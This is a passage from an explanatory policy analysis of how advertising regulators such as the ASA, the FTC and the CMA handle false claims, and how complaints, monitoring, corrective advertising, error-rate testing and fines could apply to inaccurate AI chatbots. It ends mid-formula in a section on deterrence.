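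This is a large change for a campaign that relied on persuasion. The FTC said it didn't know whether the campaign had caused it, and neither sample was representative of all weight-loss advertising. The comparison also left out websites and junk email, which advertisers can use without going through a publisher, so some of the worst advertisers may have moved there. Others may have changed their wording, since a testimonial can suggest an impossible result without making a listed claim. Almost half of the 2004 ads used testimonials, and in 40% of those somebody claimed to have lost at least 40 pounds.

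The list was useful because nobody needed scientific training to apply it. In later guidance, the FTC suggests that media companies train sales staff to speak to a supervisor when an ad contains one of the seven claims. An AI company could screen its chatbot's answers similarly, because a few statements are false no matter who is asking. The chatbot is never a human or a licensed pharmacist, so software could block answers in which it claims to be either, except in role-play the user has asked for. But a short list can't cover statements like "these two medicines are safe together", which is true of many pairs and dangerously false of others.

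### A complaint's path through the ASA

A British traveller who buys earbuds because an online ad says they translate 40 languages, then finds they translate only 12, can complain to the ASA for free. The traveller has to send a link to the ad and a screenshot of it, usually within three months of the ad's last appearance. One complaint can be enough to start a case.

Staff first decide whether the code covers the ad and whether the ad seems to break it. About 80% of complaints raise no issue under the rules, according to the ASA's *Complaints and investigations*. For the rest, staff consider how much harm the ad could do, what their intervention would achieve and how much work it would be worth. The complaint can then end in several ways, each with its own target time:

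| Outcome | What the ASA does | Target, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| Outside remit | Closes the case or points the complainant to another body | 10 |
| No additional investigation | Keeps a record for its own intelligence | 15, or 20 if the ASA Council decides |
| Advice notice | Explains the problem to the advertiser, without asking for a promise to fix it | 25 |
| Informal investigation | Asks the advertiser to agree to change or withdraw the ad, and publishes its name | 35 |
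| Formal investigation | Publishes a ruling by the ASA Council | 60 for simple cases of harm or offence, 115 for all others |

A claim about 40 languages would probably need a formal investigation if the seller defended it. The seller would have seven working days to reply with its evidence, including the full text of any study it relied on, because the ASA doesn't usually accept an abstract. ASA staff would then write a draft recommendation and give both sides five working days to comment.

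The ASA Council, whose 12 members mostly have no background in advertising, decides the case from written papers, without hearings. Either side then has 21 days to ask an Independent Reviewer to review the decision. The party asking must identify a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process, or offer relevant evidence that it couldn't reasonably have supplied earlier. The reviewer can send the case back to the Council, but the Council makes the final decision.

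The ASA's target for formal non-broadcast investigations is 115 working days, and it met that target in 89% of them in 2025, according to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*. The target is generous, at more than five months. In one quarter of 2025, an average of 167 days passed between an ad's publication and the ruling on it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Many online campaigns are over by then, as WiggyDog's was. In exceptional cases the ASA can tell an advertiser to withdraw an ad before the ruling.

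Advertisers usually lose when a complaint reaches a ruling. The ASA published 71 rulings between mid-August and mid-November 2025 and upheld the complaint in full in 94% of them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Advertising Quarterly* (2025). The rate is high mostly because staff have already closed the weak complaints and settled many of the easy ones.

If the traveller complained instead about a chatbot that invented a visa rule, the ASA would probably close the case at the first stage, because its codes cover ads and not what a product does.

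### Challenges from competitors

A rival maker of earbuds is better placed to investigate than the traveller. It owns testing equipment, knows how companies in its trade inflate their figures, and loses sales when customers believe a false claim. The ASA takes complaints from competitors, but the rival must agree to be named, and it normally has to write to the advertiser first and allow five working days for a substantive reply.

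In the United States, the rival could take the dispute to NAD, where the seller would have to support the claim. NAD would decide what the ad conveyed and whether the evidence was good enough, then recommend that the seller keep, change or drop the claim. An ordinary NAD case takes about as long as a formal ASA investigation.

Competitor challenges at the National Advertising Division (NAD) should suit claims about AI performance. A developer can subscribe to a rival's chatbot and run thousands of questions through it within days, which no ordinary customer would do. The developer can then show NAD where the chatbot falls short of its advertised accuracy.

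Competitors are much less help with a fault that the whole industry shares. If every developer advertises benchmark scores from a setup that customers never get, a company that challenged a rival's figure would invite a challenge to its own. A developer also gains little by proving that a rival's chatbot gives bad advice about medicines if its own chatbot does the same.

### False claims that nobody reports

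People can complain only about what they notice. A shopper who sees an ad for a £20 jacket and then a price of £25 at checkout can spot the difference and knows who is responsible. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the answer. If they feel ill afterwards, they may blame the illness they were treating, and if they feel fine, they have no reason to doubt the answer, even if it was wrong.

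Economists call these credence goods, meaning that buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. Car repairs and medical treatment are examples.

Regulators receive fewer complaints about false claims that people rarely notice. Suppose 10,000 people see a false price, half of them notice, and one in 500 of those complains. The regulator receives ten complaints. If 10,000 people get a false answer about medicines but only 100 ever find out, the same complaint rate would produce an average of 0.2 complaints, so the regulator would probably receive none. A regulator that set its priorities by counting complaints would investigate the false price and overlook the false answer about medicines.

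Complaints also depend on people seeing the same thing. According to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads*, the ASA received 12,383 complaints about 4,008 TV ads in 2024, or roughly three per ad, and 20,423 complaints about 16,530 online ads, or about 1.2 per ad. A few notorious TV ads may account for some of the difference, but online audiences are also more scattered. A chatbot's answer may be seen by only one person. Even if several users complained about the same false belief, the regulator would receive differently worded answers to different questions and would have to work out that they had a common cause.

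Health claims are prominent in the ASA's rulings. Medicines and weight loss were the most common topics in one quarter of 2025. But Taylor Wessing attributes this to the ASA's own growing interest in the area, and the ASA can open a case without a complaint.

### The ASA's own searches

The ASA has moved much of its effort from answering complaints to looking for problems. In 2012 it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints casework. By the end of 2025 it spent 45% on proactive work and 38% on complaints casework.

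Most of the proactive work now uses the Active Ad Monitoring system, which the ASA built itself. It works in a loop:

1. The system collects ads from social media, search engines and websites, using public sources, the ASA's own tools and data from other companies.
2. AI models screen the ads for a chosen subject, such as gambling or cosmetic surgery.
3. The models flag ads that may break a rule, with an explanation of the possible problem.
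4. ASA experts receive a list of these each week and review them.
5. Where the experts find a breach, they contact the advertiser or work with the platform to remove the ad.
6. The ASA uses what the experts learned to improve the system.

The models don't decide cases. The ASA says AI systems "cannot make the careful judgements" that regulation requires, while people could never read all online advertising.

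Software can tell that an ad promises earbuds that translate 40 languages, but not whether they do. Because advertisers must hold evidence for their claims, the ASA can use the software to find every ad with a claim like "99% accurate" and ask for proof instead of testing the products itself. This would work well for claims about what an AI product can do, but much less well for claims the product makes in its answers, because no comparable rule makes a company hold evidence for each answer its chatbot gives.

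The ASA has also used the system to estimate how many advertisers follow its rules. In one trial it collected nearly 6,000 paid ads for alcohol and related products from early 2025 and had AI models check them against its alcohol rules. It concluded that about 96% complied and 1–3% probably didn't. Among ads for alcohol-free products, about 48% had a possible problem, mostly because they didn't state the alcohol content clearly. The ASA notes that the models found problem ads that had drawn no complaints.

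The 96% compliance figure depends on how well the models detected breaches. The experts reviewed the ads that the models flagged, so a breach the models missed would presumably have counted as compliance. The ASA was also judging the success of its own system against its own rules. A stronger test would have outsiders examine a random sample of all the ads, without knowing which ones the models had flagged.

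In another study, the ASA collected 50,000 pieces of content by 390 British influencers on Instagram and TikTok, and its experts checked a sample of the posts that looked like ads. About 57% had a proper label, 9% had an unclear one, and 34% had none. In 2021 only 35% had complied, but that study covered only Instagram, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The gap between the two studies' figures is probably more informative than either figure alone. Alcohol companies have long faced strict rules and public suspicion, and many can afford lawyers. Influencers often work alone and may not know the rules. AI advertisers include both kinds of seller, from a handful of famous developers to the makers of thousands of small apps built on their models, so a good result for the famous developers would be weak evidence about the app makers.

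Regulators can also use monitoring to check whether a ruling changed an industry's behaviour. The ASA says that after it ruled against airlines in 2023 for misleading sustainability claims, it scanned about 140,000 ads and found only five clear breaches. Airlines may have improved their evidence or stopped talking about the environment, and the count of breaches doesn't show which.

### Ads removed and harm prevented

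In 2025 the ASA resolved over 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads. Its monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million ads and supported 36 projects. Advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 ads as a result of the ASA's work.

Those totals measure the ASA's activity, not the harm it prevented. A withdrawn ad might have reached ten people or ten million, and it might have been about to end anyway. In the totals, a dangerous medical claim counts the same as a missing label, and a withdrawn ad counts the same as one with a corrected sentence. An advertiser may also replace a banned ad with another that misleads in a new way. To estimate the harm prevented, the ASA would need to know how many more people would have seen each ad, how many would have believed it, and what they would have lost.

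Year-to-year changes in the number of ads changed or withdrawn are hard to interpret. In 2024 the system scanned 28 million ads, and the ASA had 33,903 changed or withdrawn. The next year it scanned about twice as many, but the number changed or withdrawn fell by a third. Advertisers may have become more honest, or the ASA may have chosen subjects with fewer breaches or spent longer on harder cases. A high number in any one year is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the regulator is effective or that many ads break the rules.

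The FTC's weight-loss survey comes closer to a useful measure, because it measured the share of ads in similar media that made the same false claims before and after the campaign. An AI regulator could likewise ask the same products the same questions every few months and publish the share of wrong answers. A company would then get no credit for removing 20,000 bad answers if its chatbot kept producing new ones at the same rate.

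### Testing chatbots on voting questions

Researchers outside the AI companies tried such tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Voting rules suit these tests because officials publish the right answers, and because a voter who relies on a wrong deadline may not discover the mistake until it's too late.

The largest test covered seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. A nonprofit commissioned it from the firm Dewey Digital, which took its questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions. By late October, the firm had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close election races (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

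In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The rate of these faults varied more by service than by question. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or misstated a fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

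Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in a nonprofit's test because part of it used the developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website. The objection is reasonable for any test of this kind, since a company can add instructions and filters to its consumer app that developers don't get. Testers can easily settle it by asking the same questions through the app and the developer interface and publishing both error rates.

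An earlier test shows how much work it takes to decide whether an answer is wrong. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models questions in English and Spanish about voting in ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They first used official sources to compile a full answer to each ordinary question, including deadlines and exceptions. An AI model then looked for possible errors in the responses, and seven analysts made the final decisions. They re-examined 300 responses to check whether their decisions had been consistent.

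They found that 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, against 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The team chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the models would probably fail less often across the country as a whole.

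Both tests found worse answers in Spanish than in English, a problem that an English-speaking reviewer would miss. De la Fuente and colleagues reported that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. In the larger test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker who gets a less complete answer doesn't see the English one, and so has little basis for a complaint.

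Outside tests can also show what a chatbot does well. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false claims about elections, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. Complaints could not have produced that figure, because people don't report correct answers.

One round of testing goes out of date quickly. States United's *AI and Elections* found incomplete and inconsistent answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI even as accuracy was improving. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand and influence how AI affects politics.

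### Private and personalised answers

Real users don't talk to chatbots the way testers do. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, in a new conversation. A voter might tell a chatbot that they live in Ohio, move to Texas, and months later ask only "when do I register?" The chatbot could then give the correct deadline for Ohio. A test that names the state in every question would never reveal that mistake. In a long conversation, a user who keeps pressing a false claim may also eventually get the model to agree.

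Testers can imitate some of this by creating accounts with invented histories, but they still have to guess which histories matter, and the companies are much better placed to know. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide.

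The candidate questions in the largest outside test were about races for Congress and governor. They did not cover the contests in which Claude's users most often wanted help deciding, though the researchers could hardly have known beforehand which those would be. Anthropic's figures show what people asked about, but not how many of them got a wrong answer. To measure the error rate in real use, a regulator would need to sample the companies' own records of conversations, while protecting users' privacy, and check the answers against an independent source.

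## Remedies that stop or correct a claim

A regulator that finds a false claim usually tells the company to stop making it. Suppose a company has advertised for three years that its chatbot is as reliable as a pharmacist, and a regulator makes it take the ads down. People who saw the ads may still trust the chatbot, because nobody has told them the claim was false.

Five remedies stop or correct a claim without supervising the company or taking its money. They differ mainly in who finds out about the problem.

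| Remedy | What it involves | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | The company may not repeat the claim | Possibly nobody |
| Published adverse ruling | The regulator publishes its decision | People who read the decision or news about it |
| Compulsory disclosure | The company adds a fact without which its ad or product would mislead | People who see the ad or use the product from then on |
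| Notice to past customers | The company contacts people who have already bought | Those customers |
| Corrective advertisement | The company's new ads contradict its old claim | Anyone who sees the new ads, including future buyers |

An order to stop often covers more than the original claim. When the FTC found that the maker of Doan's pills had no proof the pills worked better than other painkillers for back pain, the agency's order covered unsupported claims about any of the company's over-the-counter painkillers. Lawyers call this "fencing-in". A similar order against an AI company would still apply if the company renamed its chatbot.

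Disclosures and corrective ads are easy to confuse. The FTC made the sellers of Geritol, an iron supplement advertised for tiredness, disclose that most tired people don't lack iron, because the current ads were misleading without that fact. A corrective ad instead corrects a false belief left by earlier ads, even if the new ad would be accurate without the correction.

### The case for correction

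Gupta (2023), in *Correcting Corrective Advertising*, argues that ending a false claim doesn't end the harm, because customers keep buying while they still believe it. This argument holds only if the ads played a large part in creating or reinforcing the belief and the belief lasts after the ads stop, since a claim that people soon forget doesn't need correcting.

The idea of corrective advertising came from law students who complained in the late 1960s that Campbell's had hidden marbles in a bowl of soup to push the solid ingredients up for a photograph. The FTC didn't order a correction in that case, but in 1971 it obtained one from the makers of Profile Bread, whose ads to dieters had been misleading. In the new ads, a celebrity explained that a slice of Profile had seven fewer calories than a slice of other bread because it was thinner.

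### Listerine

The leading case concerned ads that presented Listerine, a mouthwash that kills bacteria, as a remedy for colds, which are caused by viruses. Wright (1977) sets out the history in the appeal court's opinion, *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*. Listerine went on sale in 1879, and its makers had advertised it to the public since 1921, partly for colds and sore throats. The FTC issued a complaint in 1972 and, after hearings with 46 witnesses, found in December 1975 that the claims were false.

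Warner-Lambert relied on a four-year study in which schoolchildren who gargled with Listerine had fewer colds. The comparison group got no placebo for the first two years, and for the last two it got coloured water that didn't smell or taste like Listerine, so the children probably knew which group they were in.

The FTC ordered the company to stop making the claims and to include a correction in every Listerine ad: "Contrary to prior advertising, Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or ..." In print, the correction had to be at least as large as the main text and separate from it. On television, viewers had to see and hear it at the same time, with no music or other sound.

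The duty lasted until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, its average annual budget for the ten years to March 1972. Advertising less would only have made the duty last longer.

The FTC used Warner-Lambert's own marketing surveys to show that the belief would last. About 70% of consumers recalled colds and sore throats as a main theme of Listerine's ads. In summer, after about six months without such ads, 64% still did. An expert testified that belief in the claim would decline by no more than 5% a year.

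The court upheld the correction by two votes to one. Wright found it "more than a little peculiar" for the company to argue that its commercials had no effect on what people believed. But the court removed the phrase "Contrary to prior advertising". It thought the phrase could only attract attention or humiliate the company, and the display rules already ensured that the correction would attract attention. The FTC had reviewed the cold claims five times since 1932 without acting, so Warner-Lambert might have made them in good faith.

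Judge Robb dissented. Listerine does freshen breath, and Robb objected that the company could no longer make that true claim in an ad without a disclaimer about something else. Wright answered that people read a new ad with the old ones in mind. An earlier court had reasoned similarly about Royal Baking Powder. Its makers had praised its cream of tartar for 60 years, then switched to cheaper phosphate and kept the look of the label.

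A company that builds a chatbot's reputation on one model and then replaces it with a cheaper, less accurate one under the same name is in much the same position as Royal, even if its new ads no longer mention accuracy.

### What the Listerine correction achieved

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine* reported. The corrective ads began in autumn 1978, six years after the complaint, and ran for about 18 months. Armstrong, Gurol and Russ then found that the false beliefs, weighted by how much they mattered to people's choice of mouthwash, had fallen by only 21%. A survey by Mazis found an 11% fall in the beliefs themselves. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, if the expert's estimate of up to 5% a year was right.

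These figures measure beliefs, not sales. The best clue about sales is a survey for the FTC that Gurol and Sotnick quote in *Does Corrective Advertising Affect the True Claims?* It found that the correction made no significant difference to how well the commercials conveyed their sales messages. Viewers apparently still understood that the ad was promoting Listerine. But according to Gupta, a field study of another corrective campaign, for STP's motor oil additive, found that it affected people's intention to buy.

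Companies worried that a correction would also weaken belief in their truthful claims. Gurol and Sotnick showed 108 students a deceptive Listerine ad, then showed some of them a corrective ad that also listed true benefits, such as preventing bad breath. Belief in those benefits rose, which isn't surprising, since the corrective ad promoted them and students in a laboratory have to watch. Two earlier experiments had found that a correction also weakened the belief that Listerine kills germs, though people may have thought of germs and colds as the same thing. *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) found a small but significant drop in the company's reputation over four national telephone surveys.

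The correction wasn't very harmful to Warner-Lambert or very effective. A year's budget was a modest amount to spend countering more than 50 years of advertising.

### Why the FTC rarely orders corrections

The FTC considered corrective ads in three painkiller cases in the early 1980s but ordered none because it lacked proof. It next ordered them in a contested case in 1999, over Doan's pills. Their maker, by then part of Novartis, had spent $65 million over eight years on ads implying that the pills were better for back pain than other painkillers. The FTC required a correction in most Doan's ads for at least a year.

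The commissioners disagreed about whether the belief would last. In a survey seven months after the ads stopped, people who knew Doan's were more likely to think it superior for back pain than people who knew a rival brand were to think that brand superior. Swindle (1999), in *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*, pointed out that nobody had asked respondents whether they had seen the ads. Doan's had long been sold for back pain, which could explain the belief. In tests, only 1% to 8% of viewers remembered the claim one to three days after seeing it. Swindle also thought the FTC had to show that the belief would last until the correction ended, more than four years after the last deceptive ad.

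The memory tests are weaker evidence than they look. In an earlier case about Anacin, another painkiller, the FTC (1981) cited expert testimony that a belief about a product can last long after people forget the information that created it. A federal court upheld the Doan's order in 2000. Swindle's point about other causes is harder to answer, and would be harder still with AI, because people form their views of chatbots from news, friends and daily use. A regulator would struggle to trace a belief to one company's slogan.

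Gupta thinks the remedy is rare mainly because it takes the FTC so much work. The agency has to set the wording, budget and length of each campaign, defend those choices in court and then check that the company complies. Gupta suggests standard rules for these details, and a presumption in favour of correction for claims that ordinary people can't check, such as those about health. Standard rules would save time, which matters more for AI than it did for mouthwash. Listerine's formula never changed, but a correction that took six years could describe a chatbot that no longer exists. It could even be false if the company had since fixed the fault.

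### Cases where stopping helped

Two studies show that an order to stop can change what people buy even when no correction is issued. The first concerns fake news sites that promoted diet products. On one of them, an invented reporter claimed to have lost 25 pounds in four weeks on an acai berry cleanse, according to Chicago Booth's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In*. In 2011 the FTC acted against ten companies behind such sites and had the sites shut down. The shops selling the products stayed open, so Rao (2018), in *Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising*, could estimate how much business the fake news had brought in.

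Rao applied difference-in-differences to 2010–11 browsing records from a panel of 100,000 American internet users, comparing the change at the affected sites with the change elsewhere over the same period. Visits to the product sites fell by 6% to 15%. Visits through ordinary online ads rose, so some people seem to have been looking for such products anyway. Traffic also rose at other sites with words like "acai" or "cleanse" in their names, which was an improvement only if those sites were more honest.

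A company can also obey an order but still open a new site under another name. *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight-Loss Berry?* (Nguyen and Bhattacharjya, 2022) explains that Rao checked for this by looking for new sites whose names combined words like "news" or "report" with a number. An AI regulator would need a similar check for apps that reappear under new names with the same claims.

In *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?*, Kong and Rao studied four brands that removed the “Made in USA” label after FTC investigations. Weekly sales of Gorilla Glue fell by 2%, Loctite glues by 6% and Tramontina cookware by nearly 20%, according to Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little*. Sales of Gorilla Tape also declined. Publicity about the investigations might have contributed to the declines, so Kong and Rao also ran about 900 eBay auctions of American-made screen protectors,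 varying only whether the listing included the claim. Screen protectors listed with the claim sold for 7 cents more, a 28% premium. The items were very cheap, and the researchers warn that the premium on a laptop would probably be much smaller.

Stopping the claim probably worked in these cases because people saw it just before they bought, as when a shopper reads "Made in USA" on a packet. A Listerine buyer, by contrast, could act on a commercial from last winter. AI subscriptions are more like Listerine, since a customer who signed up because of a false accuracy figure may keep paying every month without seeing the ad again.

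Notice to past buyers is the better remedy for that customer. In 2021 the FTC settled with companies that had sold prisoners' families "unlimited" phone plans that provided no calls at all. The companies had to put corrections on their websites and email customers in words the FTC had approved. Workado, the seller of the AI detector, likewise had to email its subscribers about its settlement. This precedent is small but useful, because a teacher who had accused a student relying on the advertised 98% would have a reason to look at the case again.

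### When people ignore disclosures

A correction or disclosure does nothing for people who don't notice it. Gupta cites research on savings accounts that called consumers' inattention "a fundamental barrier" to useful disclosure. Gupta also cites a 2015 study of prescription drug advertising, in which people who saw a corrective ad after a false one believed the false claim less. But experiments like this usually make people look at the correction, while people at home can scroll past it.

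People can also read a correction, accept it and later forget it. Shaping Tomorrow's World describes a theory that memory stores a retraction as a tag attached to the original claim. Someone who recalls the claim without thinking hard may remember "Listerine helps with colds" but forget the "not true" tag. Warning people before they see false information seems to reduce this effect, which is a reason to put a disclosure before a chatbot's answer instead of after it.

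Delay may also weaken corrections. In 2006, a court ruled against the big American tobacco companies and ordered corrective statements, which the companies fought in appeals for years. Walton College's *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation* reports that researchers followed 470 smokers and non-smokers and found that the campaign had no significant effect on anti-smoking beliefs. Gupta blames the delay and suggests that the statements revived old false beliefs. The campaign may also have had little to change because most people already knew smoking was dangerous.

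The company shouldn't write the message alone. Gupta cites Philip Morris's anti-smoking campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke.", which made attitudes towards tobacco more favourable. For AI, a regulator could set the wording of a disclosure and require it when it matters, such as when a user asks about medicines. The disclosure should also be in the language of the conversation. The Listerine order had a similar rule for ads in Spanish, and chatbots have given worse answers about voting in Spanish than in English.

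Tying a correction to an advertising budget, like Listerine's $10 million, would work poorly for an AI company because a popular chatbot may need little advertising. The regulator could instead require the company to show each user the correction a set number of times inside the product.

### Ordering a model to stop

WiggyDog could comply with the ASA's robot dog ruling by deleting a video. If a chatbot tends to tell people that two particular medicines are safe together when they aren't, its developer has no single text to delete. If the developer blocks one sentence, the chatbot may still make the same claim in other words. An order to stop would therefore have to describe the false belief that the chatbot must not give users, and include a way to test whether it still does.

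A reasonable procedure would be:

1. The company changes the product, by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or adding a filter.
2. Independent testers ask about the same medicines in ways the company hasn't seen, including brand names, misspellings, other languages and questions late in a long conversation.
3. They also ask about pairs that really are safe. A chatbot that calls every combination dangerous has replaced one false claim with another, and might frighten someone into skipping a medicine they need.
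4. The company repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, because a new version may bring the old mistake back.

As with the AI detector, a short run of correct answers proves little. The chatbot would need to answer about 300 questions in a row correctly to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. The questions have to vary as real users' questions do, since 300 nearly identical questions are practically the same test. If 10,000 people a month ask about the two medicines, even a 1% error rate means about 100 wrong answers a month.

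An order never to repeat a claim is difficult to apply to a model, because one lapse in a million conversations would violate it, even if the company had done everything it reasonably could. An order could instead set a maximum error rate for most subjects, and a lower one where a mistake could injure someone. A complete ban is more realistic for a few statements that software can reliably catch, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed pharmacist.

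Publishing the ruling would help users in the meantime. Gupta cites research on how much press coverage and word of mouth influence what people believe after an FTC case. The regulator should publish the fault and the error rate but keep some test questions private, so the company can't train the model to answer only those questions correctly.

### Telling users that an answer was wrong

Fixing a chatbot doesn't help people who have already received a wrong answer. Warner-Lambert couldn't identify who had used Listerine for colds because of its ads, so it had to address its correction to the public. An AI company may have conversations saved under users' accounts, so it could search for the faulty answer and send a correction only to the people who received it.

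In a correction, the company should say what was wrong, give the right information and explain what to do next. The correction also has to arrive in time. A warning about two medicines may be urgent, and a corrected voting deadline is no use after the election. Companies should save corrections, like warnings beside answers, for mistakes that matter.

A search for conversations containing the dangerous answer would miss some and wrongly flag others. Suppose users had 10 million conversations about medicines, and 2,000 contained that answer. A search that finds 90% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce 1,800 useful warnings and about 10,000 unnecessary ones. Checking the flagged conversations more closely would remove many of the mistakes, but a person or a program would have to read more of what users wrote about their health.

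The main drawback of this remedy is the risk to privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses they haven't mentioned to their families, and an email naming a medicine could reveal an illness to anybody who shares the inbox. The email could just ask the user to sign in to read a correction. Software could do most of the searching inside the company's own systems, and the company could tell the regulator only how many people it warned.

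Companies could also use a duty to notify as an excuse to keep conversations longer. Users who delete their history, or choose not to save it, have a good claim to be left alone, even though the company then can't warn them. For those users, the company could post a public notice and show a general correction the next time anyone asks about the same medicines. A regulator could limit the duty to conversations the company already holds, so that nobody has to give up privacy for a possible future warning.

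## Remedies that take money or impose supervision

A company that withdraws and corrects a false claim may still keep the money it made from the claim. Suppose an AI company sells 10,000 subscriptions at $100 each by falsely advertising that its chatbot is as reliable as a pharmacist, and spends $700,000 running the service. A refund order, called restitution, would return up to $1 million to customers. A disgorgement order would make the company give up its $300,000 profit. A civil penalty is a fine paid to the government, and its size depends on the law the company broke, not on what anyone lost or gained.

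Regulators can also restrict what the company does next. A ban bars it from a line of business. A fencing-in order, like the one over Doan's pills, lets it keep trading but covers claims about its other products too. Under supervision, the company has to report to the regulator or let outsiders assess it, sometimes for 20 years.

### What the FTC lost in *AMG Capital*

For decades the FTC had a quick way to get money from first-time offenders. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, and many appeals courts held that the power to grant one included the power to order refunds or the surrender of gains. One court used this power to order Scott Tucker, who ran companies that made deceptive payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion.

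The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* in April 2021. The Court reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct and so does not cover refunds for past conduct. Another part of the Act, Section 19, already allowed refunds under strict conditions, and Congress would hardly have written those conditions if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

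The FTC now has to bring two cases to get money for an ordinary first offence, as the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must first win an administrative case and wait for the order to become final. Then it must sue in federal court under Section 19, generally within a three-year limit, and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

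That last condition is hard to meet in cases about unsupported claims. A company in Workado's position, with real test results but from the wrong kind of text, could argue that it was careless rather than dishonest, and the FTC could then win the first case but recover nothing in the second.

The FTC can still get money more directly when a company breaks a specific rule or an existing order. Each violation of an order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. A bill introduced in 2021 would have restored the power to seek refunds under Section 13(b), but five years later lawyers still described the two-case route as the FTC's only way to get money under the FTC Act alone.

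### Sums from AI cases

The amounts in FTC announcements can be far larger than the amounts companies pay.

| Case | Amount of the judgment or settlement | What the defendants must hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Air AI | $18 million | $50,000 |
| FBA Machine | $15.77 million | The contents of frozen accounts and what remains from the sale of a property |
| "Active Listening" | $930,000 | $930,000 |

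Air AI sold AI services to entrepreneurs and small businesses, allegedly by falsely promising high earnings and refunds. The FTC agreed to suspend most of the $18 million judgment because the company and its owners couldn't pay it. If customers lost as much in total as the judgment, they would recover about 28 cents of every $100 they lost. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports the $18 million without mentioning the suspension, so a reader could easily think Air AI had paid it.

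FBA Machine allegedly guaranteed people an income from online shops that ran on "AI-powered" software. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* required six financial firms to transfer the money they held for the defendants, but doesn't give the total. It suspended the rest of the judgment on the condition that the defendants' sworn financial statements were truthful. If they hid a significant asset, the full amount becomes due.

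In both cases the FTC could seek money in court because it alleged violations of specific rules, such as one on selling business opportunities. The "Active Listening" complaints alleged only violations of the FTC Act. Without a settlement, the agency would have needed two cases to get any money, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Cox Media Group settled for $880,000 and the two marketing firms for $25,000 each. The FTC made the settlements final in August, and the money is for refunds to Cox's customers (The Desk, 2026).

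An exaggerated accuracy figure for an ordinary AI product usually breaks no specific rule. That may be part of the reason Workado paid nothing and DoNotPay only $193,000. The FTC's largest AI judgments are against sellers of get-rich schemes, who had often spent or hidden the money by the time the agency reached them. An established developer could pay a large judgment, but the FTC would have more trouble winning one against it.

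### Britain's first fines

The CMA avoids these obstacles because it can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover (or £300,000, if that is more) without going to court. Its first fine for a breach of consumer law, in April 2026, was against the AA, which owns two driving schools. Their websites had left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the initial price. The CMA set the fine at £7 million, then cut it by 40% to £4.2 million because the AA admitted the breach and settled early. The AA also had to refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learners, an average of about £9 each. The refunds went to their cards automatically.

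Two more fines followed, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026). The ticket marketplace StubHub paid £889,200 for adding compulsory fees at checkout, and Marks Electrical paid £720,000 for charging customers for extras it had preselected. The CMA also fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 just for not answering a request for information. Some of the company's officers had thought the CMA's emails were a scam and blocked them.

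*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA settled seven cases between April and mid-October, with fines of over £11.8 million and more than £2.3 million for customers. The AA's case took about five months. Cases that companies contest will probably take longer. The CMA (2026) reached only a provisional finding against the ticket reseller viagogo in November, a year after opening its investigation.

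Most of these cases are easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a price includes a booking fee, but a dispute over a chatbot's accuracy could take months of expert evidence to settle. The CMA's closest case to AI is an investigation, opened in July 2026, into how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to its Microsoft 365 plans, including the addition of its AI assistant Copilot. Cochrane says the case concerns the information customers received, so it may not test any claim about how well Copilot works.

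### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about profit will avoid a false claim if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

p × F > G

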